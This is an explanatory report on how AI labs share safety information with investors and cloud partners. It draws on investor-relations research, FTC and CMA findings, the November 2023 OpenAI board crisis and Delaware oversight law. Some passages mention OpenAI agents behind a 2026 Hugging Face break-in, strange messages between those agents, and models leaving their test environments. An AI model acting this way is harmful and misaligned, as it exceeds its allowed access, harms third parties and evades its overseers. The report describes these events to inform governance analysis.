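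Safety information may also have to be passed on again at the partner, because the person who attends the briefing may have no power over money or servers and must then persuade someone who wasn't there. Informal contact could avoid most of these steps, but only if the lab lets the tester speak directly with a senior executive at the partner.

### What investors hear from listed companies

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what executives disclose in private. For *In the Mirror of the Market* (2004), Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed finance directors and investor relations managers from 13 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. They also interviewed a similar number of fund managers and sat in on eight meetings, five as guests of investors and three with a company.

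The meetings typically lasted an hour and took place once or twice a year. Executives rehearsed for them. One company held at least two "very long sessions", one with its own staff and one with outside advisers, to practice answers to every question it expected. In the researchers' view, the meetings reminded directors that shareholder value had to come first. A meeting could therefore influence a company's priorities even if the investor learned very little.

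Barker, Hendry and colleagues report in *Can company-fund manager meetings convey informational benefits* that British fund managers ranked their brief, formulaic meetings with companies as their most important sources of information, even though stock exchange rules barred companies from privately giving them price-sensitive information.

*The Benefits of Access*, a much larger study, gives the best explanation of what they gained. Becht, Franks and Wagner (2025) used GPT-4 to classify the information in notes from 4,700 private meetings that the asset manager Standard Life Investments held with companies between 2007 and 2015. They judged that 67% of the information was soft, rising to 77% in meetings that governance specialists had arranged. Only 17 meetings (0.4%) included important information that wasn't public.

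One note describes a December 2015 meeting with the chairman of Carillion, a British construction company. The chairman disclosed no secrets. He talked about a charity polo match, seemed vague about the company's prospects and came across as having a "light touch". The specialist also listed the chairman's many other jobs. Two weeks later, the asset manager's analyst downgraded the shares from "hold" to "sell", and most of its funds that held them soon cut their positions. Carillion collapsed in January 2018.

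The Carillion meeting is good evidence that an investor can learn from an executive's manner even when the executive reveals little. The investor also had a governance specialist who knew what to look for, a written note, and an easy way to sell. A partner at an AI lab might also notice that a chief executive can't explain the lab's safety plans. But selling Carillion's shares protected the asset manager's clients, not the company's workers or suppliers.

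Meetings about social and environmental risks are a closer match for AI safety, but the evidence from them is less encouraging. Solomon, Solomon and colleagues interviewed British institutional investors about these meetings for *Impression management, myth creation and fabrication in private social and environmental reporting* (2013), and concluded that both sides were staging a performance of accountability. Investors didn't usually think companies meant to deceive them, but everyone understood that financial matters came first, and the meetings seldom affected investment decisions.

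The performance stopped in a few extreme cases of fabrication, when investors demanded more transparency and further meetings, or even sold their shares. So performance had mostly, but not completely, replaced useful disclosure. Investors became serious only after they discovered severe deception, which is worrying for AI safety because such deception could go undetected.

*The emergence of integrated private reporting* (Atkins, Solomon and colleagues, 2015) later drew on interviews with 19 FTSE 100 companies and 20 British investors, and found that private meetings on finance and on social and environmental risk were starting to merge. Mainstream fund managers had begun to attend discussions of social and environmental risk, and specialists in responsible investment had begun to attend financial meetings. This may have been an improvement, but the researchers could not tell whether the financial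 side was taking these risks more seriously or absorbing and neutralising the specialists' concerns. OpenAI's decision to put its finance chief in charge of stakeholder meetings can be interpreted in the same two ways.

A cloud company that sells an AI lab's model to its own customers has a more direct interest in the model's flaws than a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies. Rules on price-sensitive information also restrict an unlisted lab such as OpenAI less than a listed company. But unlisted companies are not necessarily franker with their investors. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2021) argues that some of the largest unlisted companies have grown amid "extreme information asymmetry" and with relatively little scrutiny for fraud.

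### What the cloud partners received

The FTC staff study of cloud partnerships gives the best account of what AI labs share with their partners. The companies' internal documents show that they shared far more information with each other than a fund manager would hear in a one-hour meeting. FTC staff anonymized many of the examples and redacted some details, so it is often unclear which partnership an example describes.

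Much of the information was commercial. One cloud partner saw weekly revenue trends and updates on the lab's customers, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. At least one partner also received advance notice of important decisions. Another company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need.

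The technical access went further, giving cloud companies details of advanced models and of how the labs developed, tested and deployed them. One company called employees who worked inside its partner's teams "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge about technology and intellectual property. At least one cloud partner could see the lab's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

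FTC staff describe no safety findings, such as dangerous-capability results, incident reports or warnings from safety researchers, in what the partners shared. They mention safety in the partnerships only when quoting OpenAI's announcement of its stakeholder meetings.

This is only weak evidence that the labs kept such findings from their partners. The FTC was studying competition and did not ask about safety in its orders. It did ask for the subjects of regular meetings and for information about product launches, so it may have received some safety material that its staff did not think relevant. The testing processes that the partners could see may also have included safety tests. Microsoft did take part in safety reviews of GPT-4 through the joint Deployment Safety Board.

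A cloud partner could count on new revenue figures every week, and a contract could require the lab to provide them. OpenAI's public promise about safety was much less specific. Labs can evidently send detailed information on a fixed schedule when a partner asks for it and has enough bargaining power.

Competition between these companies may also discourage openness. One cloud partner said its lab still felt a "competitive threat" from it, and one company's internal document mentioned the risk of partners "cloning" a lab's research. If a lab fully explained how its model learned to break into computers, that might help the partner protect its customers but also build a similar model.

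### Which safety facts reach a partner

Some kinds of safety information are much more likely than others to survive a private briefing.

| Safety fact | Hard or soft? | Chance of reaching a partner | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Hard | Good, if the partner knows about the test | How the lab ran the test and what it left out |
| Incident report | Mostly hard | Fair, once the lab has recognised an incident | Disputed causes and earlier warnings |
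| Near miss | Mixed | Poor, because outsiders don't know to ask | Often the whole event |
| Staff dissent | Soft | Poor, if managers control the briefing | Who disagreed, how strongly and why |
| Doubt about a test | Soft | Poor, unless the tester is in the room | The reason to distrust a good score |

Private meetings convey evaluation scores well, partly because a partner with access to the model can repeat the test. But a score can mislead if the testers' doubts about it are left out. A partner that hears "the model refused 98% of dangerous requests" may be less well informed than one that hears "we don't trust our test yet", although the first statement sounds more precise. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring testers to attach their main doubts to every score they report.

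Incident reports contain dates, affected systems and other facts that a partner can check, but somebody first has to decide that an event is serious enough to report. Near misses often go unreported because nothing broke and the people involved would rather return to their work. A partner could ask the lab to report every case in which a model left its test environment, whether or not it did any harm. This would replace part of the judgement about seriousness with a yes-or-no question.

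Staff dissent is the hardest information to get from a briefing that managers run, because they would have to report criticism of their own decisions. Boards have the same difficulty when they rely on the chief executive. A partner's engineers who work inside the lab may hear about a dispute over lunch, so this is one subject on which a partner could easily know more than a director. But those engineers may have promised to keep what they learn confidential, and their employer may want a launch to go ahead.

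The FTC stopped collecting evidence in September 2024, so that evidence can't show what partners heard about the more serious incidents of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in soon after finding out, so it could have given Microsoft at most about two days' private warning.

A useful warning would have had to come earlier, from the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in late May. Even the people who led the company's response in early July didn't know about the messages, so an executive who briefed investors in June probably didn't either. A Microsoft engineer who happened to work with the team that noticed them might have heard sooner than OpenAI's own incident responders. But the engineer would still have had to persuade someone senior at Microsoft that a few strange messages between AI agents were worth raising with OpenAI.

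## Do investors use informal influence to press for safety?

Suppose a senior Microsoft executive heard about strange messages between OpenAI's agents and asked OpenAI to stop its tests. OpenAI could refuse, because Microsoft has no vote on its board. But Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company and sells it a lot of computing power, so refusing might be expensive. Investors in this position can change what a lab does, but most known examples concern money, products and people, and very few concern safety.

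### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, control over the decision in practice, and argues that the gap between them comes from information. In the paper's model, a principal (such as a board) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (such as management) investigates the options and proposes one. If the board has done its own research, it chooses the project it likes best. Otherwise, it usually approves management's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse.

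Suppose the board learns enough to judge for itself with probability E, and management learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. The board then has real authority with probability E, and management has it with probability

(1 − E) × e

If E is 0.4 and e is 0.8, the board decides in practice 40% of the time and management 48%. In the other 12% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If the directors become busier and E falls to 0.2, management's share rises to 64%, although its formal powers are the same. Its share would rise even further because managers work harder on their proposals when the board is less likely to overrule them.

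Urgency also moves real authority towards management. Aghion and Tirole showed that a principal investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete. A partner that needs a new model by a certain date can therefore weaken a lab's directors, without mentioning safety, by leaving them less time to investigate.

An investor can also gain real authority through knowledge. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the UK competition authority's guidance recognises that a company may follow an expert investor's advice more than the investor's shareholding would seem to justify. An investor can also change how a decision affects the people who make it. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out resignations because the principal's choice never makes the agent worse off than doing nothing, but they noted that the option to quit starts to matter when the principal's choice could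 badly hurt the agent. That option mattered a great deal at OpenAI in November 2023, when Microsoft offered the staff jobs.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the outside directors decided to dismiss Altman. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive.

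Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman on Friday that he was fired, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. In its first public statement, Microsoft (2023) said it remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team".

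By Saturday evening Microsoft had a second plan, and its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named after "responsible artificial intelligence". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella later confirmed an estimate that absorbing OpenAI's team would have cost about $25 billion, mostly because Microsoft would have had to match the employees' valuable stakes in OpenAI.

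On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Nadella also said that OpenAI's governance had to change and that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). On Tuesday morning Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

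That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

The board had full formal authority throughout and knew its own reasons, although it explained them badly to everyone else. It reversed its decision because sticking to it would probably have left the board governing a nearly empty company. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable, since hundreds of people could leave together without losing their pay or colleagues.

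The CMA examined the companies' internal documents and judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. At the 2026 trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. His denial may well be true, because Microsoft's open job offer to all of OpenAI's staff made a demand unnecessary.

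Microsoft seems to have wanted to keep the team together and away from its rivals. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had worried that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join Google or xAI. Keeping the team together could have been good for safety if the staff would otherwise have gone to labs with weaker oversight than OpenAI's. But nobody at Microsoft appears to have made that argument at the time.

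### The texts about the new board

While Altman was negotiating his return on 21 November, he exchanged messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should supervise him. The names of rejected candidates were originally blacked out in a court exhibit, but they became public when Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, and GeekWire published many of them.

| Candidate | What Microsoft's executives said | Outcome |
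|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected, and Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, games executive and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, but Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
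| Larry Summers, former Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |

Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. The executives otherwise discussed candidates' temperament and experience. Smith called one candidate "solid, thoughtful, calm" and another "firm, practical". Scott's longer list included a co-chair of Human Rights Watch, so they looked beyond business, but none of the people they suggested had a safety background.

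When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He saw the challenge as finding directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

Nadella had some reason to see it that way. The board had said publicly only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from its members. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes part of a 19 November email in which Scott described Sutskever to colleagues as "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. Microsoft's executives therefore thought they were dealing with a personal rift and an inexperienced board.

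But the CMA found that they dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, who had strong reasons to want the directors gone. Some of the directors' distrust concerned safety reviews, including one that Microsoft had skipped in India. To find out whether safety was the problem, an investor would have had to listen to the directors before helping to replace them.

Microsoft's defence is that Altman and others at OpenAI asked for its opinions and that the board could have ignored them. The best evidence for this is the appointment of Summers. Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and Summers joined even though Microsoft's Smith objected to him. The CMA similarly found that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was "not decisive". GeekWire called the messages "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems too strong, since Microsoft's objection didn't keep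 Summers off the board.

Still, the defence describes only formal authority. Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" his proposal, which suggests that their consent mattered. The directors were free to ignore Microsoft's views, but they knew that it had offered to employ their entire staff. OpenAI says its board oversees safety, yet in these messages its chief executive was discussing his future supervisors with the company's largest investor. He told the Microsoft group that he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

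Musk accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, but no court has decided whether it did. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never reached that question because they found he had sued too late.

### Influence without many formal rights

The texts cover one unusual week, but the CMA looked at the whole partnership. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, despite having relatively few formal rights. The CMA did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because Microsoft could not determine that policy by itself.

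The CMA based its finding partly on cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence", though the published decision omits most of the details. Trial documents provide some of them. According to GeekWire, Murati wrote in 2022 that the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see this before Microsoft made its next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

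The next January, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he could be flexible and asked what date Nadella preferred. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best", Nadella replied. Altman had his own reason to hurry, because demand for ChatGPT had exceeded its capacity. But the exchange shows that an investor may need to say very little when the lab's chief executive asks what it prefers.

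Microsoft could also apply pressure through its supply of computing power. It was OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly, and the CMA thought this might make OpenAI less willing to act independently. Microsoft loosened the arrangement in January 2025. This reduced its leverage but didn't end it, because Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

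Microsoft's exclusive licence also gave it influence over OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did make its deal with Apple, find new investors, and add ChatGPT features for Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's storage service. The CMA concluded from examples like these that Microsoft's influence had limits.

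The two companies' statements call for caution. Microsoft admitted to the CMA that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the admission carried little risk because the deadline for investigating a change in 2019 had passed. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had any such influence, but in September 2024, when it was about to negotiate its restructuring with Microsoft, it described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs. The CMA's conclusion is more reliable than either company's account because it is based partly on internal documents from before these arguments began.

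The CMA's finding, however, concerns commercial policy, which in UK merger law means a company's behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial objectives. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA did not need to test the claim about safety work, so its decision shows that Microsoft had the means to press for caution but not whether it ever tried.

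OpenAI's restructuring is a better test because it required Microsoft's consent. Under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment. Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, which gave it an effective veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that the approval requirement covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI was under pressure to reach a deal because a large SoftBank-led investment depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

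Microsoft and the attorneys general both had leverage over the restructuring, but the attorneys general got far more for safety. They secured the safety committee's power to halt a release, while Microsoft's terms were almost entirely commercial, apart from the undefined "safety guardrails". Microsoft may have asked for more on safety in private, or thought the attorneys general were handling it.

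### How often private pressure works

Investors have pressed ordinary companies in private for decades, and a few have let researchers read their files. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) studies letters from TIAA-CREF, a large American pension manager, about how companies were governed. *Returns to Shareholder Activism* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2008) uses the records of a British fund, run by Hermes, that bought shares in struggling companies to change them.

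Environmental and social requests are more like safety requests. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large investor that raised these issues as well as governance. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) is the latest version of their later study of groups of investors who worked together through the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network founded with United Nations support.

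| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carleton and colleagues | 45 companies, 1992–96 | Agreement more than 95% of the time; at least 87% of companies then acted on it |
| Becht and colleagues | 41 investments, 30 of them with active engagement, 1998–2004 | Frequent changes in strategy and leadership; returns 4.9% a year above the market after fees |
| Karakaş | 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 US companies, 1999–2009 | 18% success: 24% on governance, 13% on environmental and social issues |
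| Dimson and colleagues | 1,077 engagements with recorded outcomes, from projects begun in 2007–15 | 52.7% success on environmental and social issues |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers defined success differently and the investors asked for different things. A company can change a governance rule fairly cheaply, whereas cutting pollution may require new equipment. Karakaş suggested that cost helps explain why a company's capacity to change mattered more for environmental and social requests. A request to delay a profitable AI model would probably also be among the harder ones to meet.

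The investors also had formal power in reserve. TIAA-CREF could put a proposal to a shareholder vote, and more than 70% of its cases ended in agreement without one. In Britain, holders of 10% of a company's voting shares can call a special meeting and try to remove any director. Hermes usually owned less than that but could seek support from other large shareholders. Among the 30 companies, shareholders or a chairman planned such a meeting in three cases and called only one. Hermes' staff instead met each company's executives almost ten times on average, and in over half the cases they wanted to replace the chief executive or chairman.

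Becht and colleagues believed that the threat of a meeting partly explained why Hermes could work so quietly. For partner channels, this suggests that polite private conversations often work when both sides know what the investor can do next. An investor that can only attend a briefing has much less leverage.

Private pressure can also be slow. In the study that Karakaş described, successful requests took a median of one year. Hermes' friendly investments lasted a median of nearly two years (469 trading days), and its confrontational ones about five years (1,284 trading days). AI labs release new models every few months. On that timescale, an investor could still win a better safety policy but would usually be too late to stop the release of a particular model.

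Dimson and colleagues found that having a lead investor raised the success rate of investor groups by 23% to 31%, after allowing for differences between companies and groups. The network decided which projects would have leaders, which makes it less likely that investors had volunteered for the easy cases. Leaders tended to own larger stakes and have formal procedures for engagement, and they did better when they came from the company's own country. OpenAI also brings several investors together in its stakeholder meetings, but it has not announced a lead investor for safety or any procedure for choosing one.

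Investors don't necessarily use their influence to address dangers to outsiders. In *Behind the Scenes*, McCahery, Sautner and Starks surveyed institutional investors about contacts that the public rarely sees. According to *The Threat of Exit*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at Starks's university, nearly 90% of respondents said they would act over each of three problems: poor governance, excessive pay and bad strategy. Investors who held shares for at least two years used more ways to influence management than short-term holders did. That is mildly encouraging for labs, whose main partners have signed agreements lasting many years.

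### When the investor is also a supplier, customer and rival

Microsoft is in some ways better placed than a pension fund to press OpenAI for safety. A fund with a small stake pays the full cost of pressing a company but shares the benefit with every other shareholder, so many funds don't try. Microsoft's stake is large enough to justify the effort. Its engineers also understand AI, and it can put pressure on OpenAI through the company's computing supply, sales and share price.

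Microsoft's interests make it less suited to pressing for safety. Nadella testified that Microsoft's funding of OpenAI was commercial from the beginning, according to Quartz. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on an investment of about $13 billion. Microsoft had also taken in about $9.5 billion in revenue through the partnership by March 2025. A long delay to a major model would hurt Microsoft as an investor, a seller of cloud computing and a company whose own products use the model.

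A pension fund also wants profits. Dimson and colleagues found that companies performed better after engagements with a lead investor, and concluded that environmental and social requests need not reduce returns. But investors are more likely to press for improvements that also raise profits, and research on such requests can't show whether an investor would ask an AI lab for caution that costs the investor money.

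Rivalry makes even a sincere safety request hard to interpret. In an April 2022 email, reported by GeekWire from the trial, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to how Microsoft began as a young software supplier to IBM and outgrew it. If Microsoft now asked OpenAI to hold back a model as unsafe, OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether Microsoft wanted time to finish a competing one. Microsoft's lawyers might also worry that competition authorities could ask why one rival was urging another to delay a product.

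Test results could distinguish a real safety concern from a commercial one, but only if the lab and partner share them. An investor with no AI business, such as a pension fund or Thrive Capital, would have less of a conflict of interest but would probably know less about the model.

### Have any investors asked a lab to slow down?

The clearest case of a partner contributing to caution is Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved only one of three proposed enhancements to GPT-4. It isn't known how Microsoft's members argued. The board also worked more like a formal committee than a private briefing, and Microsoft bypassed it in India.

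Other cases are weaker evidence that investors press for safety. In early 2018, before Microsoft became an investor, its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told colleagues he had suggested to Brockman that they work on "extending human intellect with AI" instead of beating humans at games. Horvitz sensed little interest. His suggestion was more a proposal about research direction than a safety demand, and Microsoft had little leverage because OpenAI was already considering other cloud suppliers.

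In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed and said he would love to hear what OpenAI should do differently. Musk had given OpenAI roughly $40 million but no longer funded it, so he had no funding to withhold. He later started a rival lab, which makes it harder to know how much of his concern was about safety.

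GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and reported no request from Microsoft to delay a model or test it more thoroughly. This is weak evidence that Microsoft never made one, because Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case and had no reason to include messages that made Microsoft look careful. Private pressure is also easy to miss. Becht and colleagues calculated that a researcher with only public information would have overlooked at least 12 of Hermes' 30 engagements.

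### Liability and reputation

Partners may well press for safety out of self-interest. Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into Copilot, its AI assistant, and sells access to them through its cloud. A dangerous fault could bring lawsuits against Microsoft and drive away its customers, many of whom know the product only by Microsoft's name. Karakaş offers some support for this argument, reporting that investors' environmental and social requests were more likely to succeed at companies with a reputation to protect, and that investors were more likely to approach such companies.

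This argument works best for common, visible faults that customers can trace to the partner. It is weaker for rare disasters, because most of the damage may fall on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost a partner $100 billion and everyone else $1,000 billion, and that delaying a model would reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The delay would be worth $1 billion to the partner and $10 billion to everyone else. If it would cost the partner $3 billion in lost sales, the partner would oppose it, even though the combined benefit is $11 billion.

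Stronger liability could change this. If the partner expected to pay half of other people's losses, the delay would be worth $6 billion to it and it would press the lab to wait. But courts would have to trace the harm to the model and hold the partner responsible, and the partner would have to be able to pay.

Liability can even discourage a partner from getting involved. An investor that asks detailed questions about safety may learn things that somebody later uses against it in court, and one that influences a lab's decisions may share the blame for them. Microsoft had to defend itself at trial against the claim that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties. Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI and added, "We have no role, to be super clear". An investor that regularly told OpenAI which models were safe to release would find that harder to say.

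## What records does each channel leave, and who can obtain them?

An investor that fears blame for a lab's decisions has a reason to put little in writing. Directors have more reason to keep records, at least in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated. If a safety disaster leads to a lawsuit there, a judge may take board minutes that don't mention safety as a sign that the directors weren't paying attention to it.

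### The duty to monitor

Directors' duty to monitor goes back to a 1996 Delaware decision about Caremark, a healthcare company. Zurn (2021), a Delaware judge, explained in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that directors can breach this duty by never trying to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. An honest but clumsy effort isn't a breach, because directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty. The Caremark decision called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

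The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more realistic. The case arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. The outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products, shut down all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers.

Jack Marchand, a shareholder, used his right to inspect the company's records before he sued (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2020). The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about what managers had to report. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The directors had heard some good news about food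 safety but not the important bad news.

The court let the suit go ahead. At that stage, judges accept a plaintiff's specific allegations and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Because the minutes didn't mention the problem, it was reasonable to infer that the board hadn't discussed it. The court did not find as fact that the directors had never talked about food safety.

### What Boeing's papers left out

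Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Shareholders then sued Boeing's directors, alleging that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. Employees could report dangers to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the directors. In summer 2018 a senior engineer at the factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off", but the directors never heard about the warning.

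Boeing's chief executive took a week to contact the directors about the first crash, which killed 189 people, and their first call about it was optional. The papers for their December meeting covered restoring profitability but not product safety. In February the directors decided to delay an investigation, and they did not set aside time for airplane safety until April, after the second crash.

Zurn allowed most of the claim against the directors to proceed. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that she inferred that evidence in the directors' favour didn't exist if it was missing from the papers Boeing handed over. Boeing's board agreed to a $237.5 million settlement before the case reached a verdict, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the claim was for the company's losses,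 not those of the victims' families.

Neither Boeing's Safety Review Board nor the OpenAI team that saw the company's agents' messages in May 2026 seems to have had a reliable way to warn directors. But a lab's directors might escape liability where Boeing's did not. OpenAI already has a safety committee, and the lack of one was among the main complaints in both cases. AI also has fewer binding safety rules than food and aircraft, and Zurn relied partly on the heavy regulation of those industries. And if a model harmed outsiders without costing the lab anything, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

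Still, this duty gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety and to record that they asked. Microsoft's executives owe OpenAI no such duty, whether they hear about a problem as observers or at a briefing.

### What a shareholder can inspect

Marchand used section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. For that purpose, they need some evidence that wrongdoing is a credible possibility, but they don't have to prove it.

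Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records". Courts usually started with formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations. A shareholder who showed a need for more could obtain directors' emails or managers' documents that had never reached the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court gave KT4 Partners, an investor in the data company Palantir, access to emails about amendments to a contract between them because Palantir had few formal records. The contract had let KT4 inspect Palantir's books, as Potter Anderson's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* explains. After the two fell out, KT4 wanted to know how Palantir had come to amend it. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Emails and Jurisdictional Use Conditions* reports that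 Palantir lacked minutes and resolutions and had not respected corporate formalities. The court added that a company that documented its actions through minutes, resolutions and official letters could probably satisfy shareholders with those alone, according to Skadden's *Supreme Court Provides Further Guidance on Demands to Inspect Electronic Communications* (2019).

Delaware companies had a good reason to keep proper minutes, because if they did business by email, shareholders could obtain the emails. In March 2025 Delaware weakened that incentive with an amendment that defined books and records as a list of nine kinds of mostly formal documents. Mayer Brown (2025) says the amendment "significantly narrows" what shareholders can normally inspect. The listed documents most useful for safety are minutes of board and committee meetings and materials that directors received in connection with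 their decisions.

The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, has two main exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". For most other records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific documents are "necessary and essential". Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raises the question of whether this second exception would override the rule in practice.

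Shareholders can't always obtain directors' informal records, even when the formal minutes are sparse. Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed in 2025 to a $12.3 billion takeover. Its shareholders asked for emails and notes from three board meetings because the minutes recorded little more than that the directors had gone into a closed session. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) found enough evidence to justify an investigation but refused the request because the shareholders hadn't proved that such notes existed or were essential. They obtained only the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed. Renck (2026) wrote in *Another “Minute About Minutes”* that gaps like these once gave shareholders ready access to informal materials.

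Robert Moran, a shareholder and former chief executive of the events company UNation, asked for its records. UNation refused, then failed to defend itself in court. In *Moran v. UNation, Inc*, Wright (2025) inferred that the company might have no proper minutes or accounts, because it hadn't shown them to Moran even when he ran it. Wright defined a functional equivalent as a document that conveys substantially the same information as the missing one, and gave Moran nearly everything he wanted.

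A company with no minutes may therefore have to produce other records in their place, while one with very thin minutes may not. Both rulings came from magistrates, whose reports a higher judge can review, and UNation's case is unusual because the company failed to appear. Even so, a lab that wanted to reveal as little as possible would now do better to keep brief minutes than none.

Directors have a much broader right to inspect records. They can examine the nine listed kinds and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and the company has to prove that a purpose is improper.

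### Notes of a stakeholder meeting

Notes of OpenAI's stakeholder meetings probably fall outside a shareholder's normal inspection right. That right covers written communications to "stockholders generally", but these briefings are for a few chosen companies. It also covers minutes of stockholders' meetings, but the briefings mix investors with commercial partners, and there is no sign that anyone votes. If nobody takes notes, a shareholder can't use the rule on functional equivalents to get substitute records, because it doesn't cover briefings.

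The notes would be easier to obtain if managers gave them to OpenAI's directors before a board decision. Section 220 still wouldn't cover Microsoft's own notes, because it extends to a company's subsidiaries but not to its investors.

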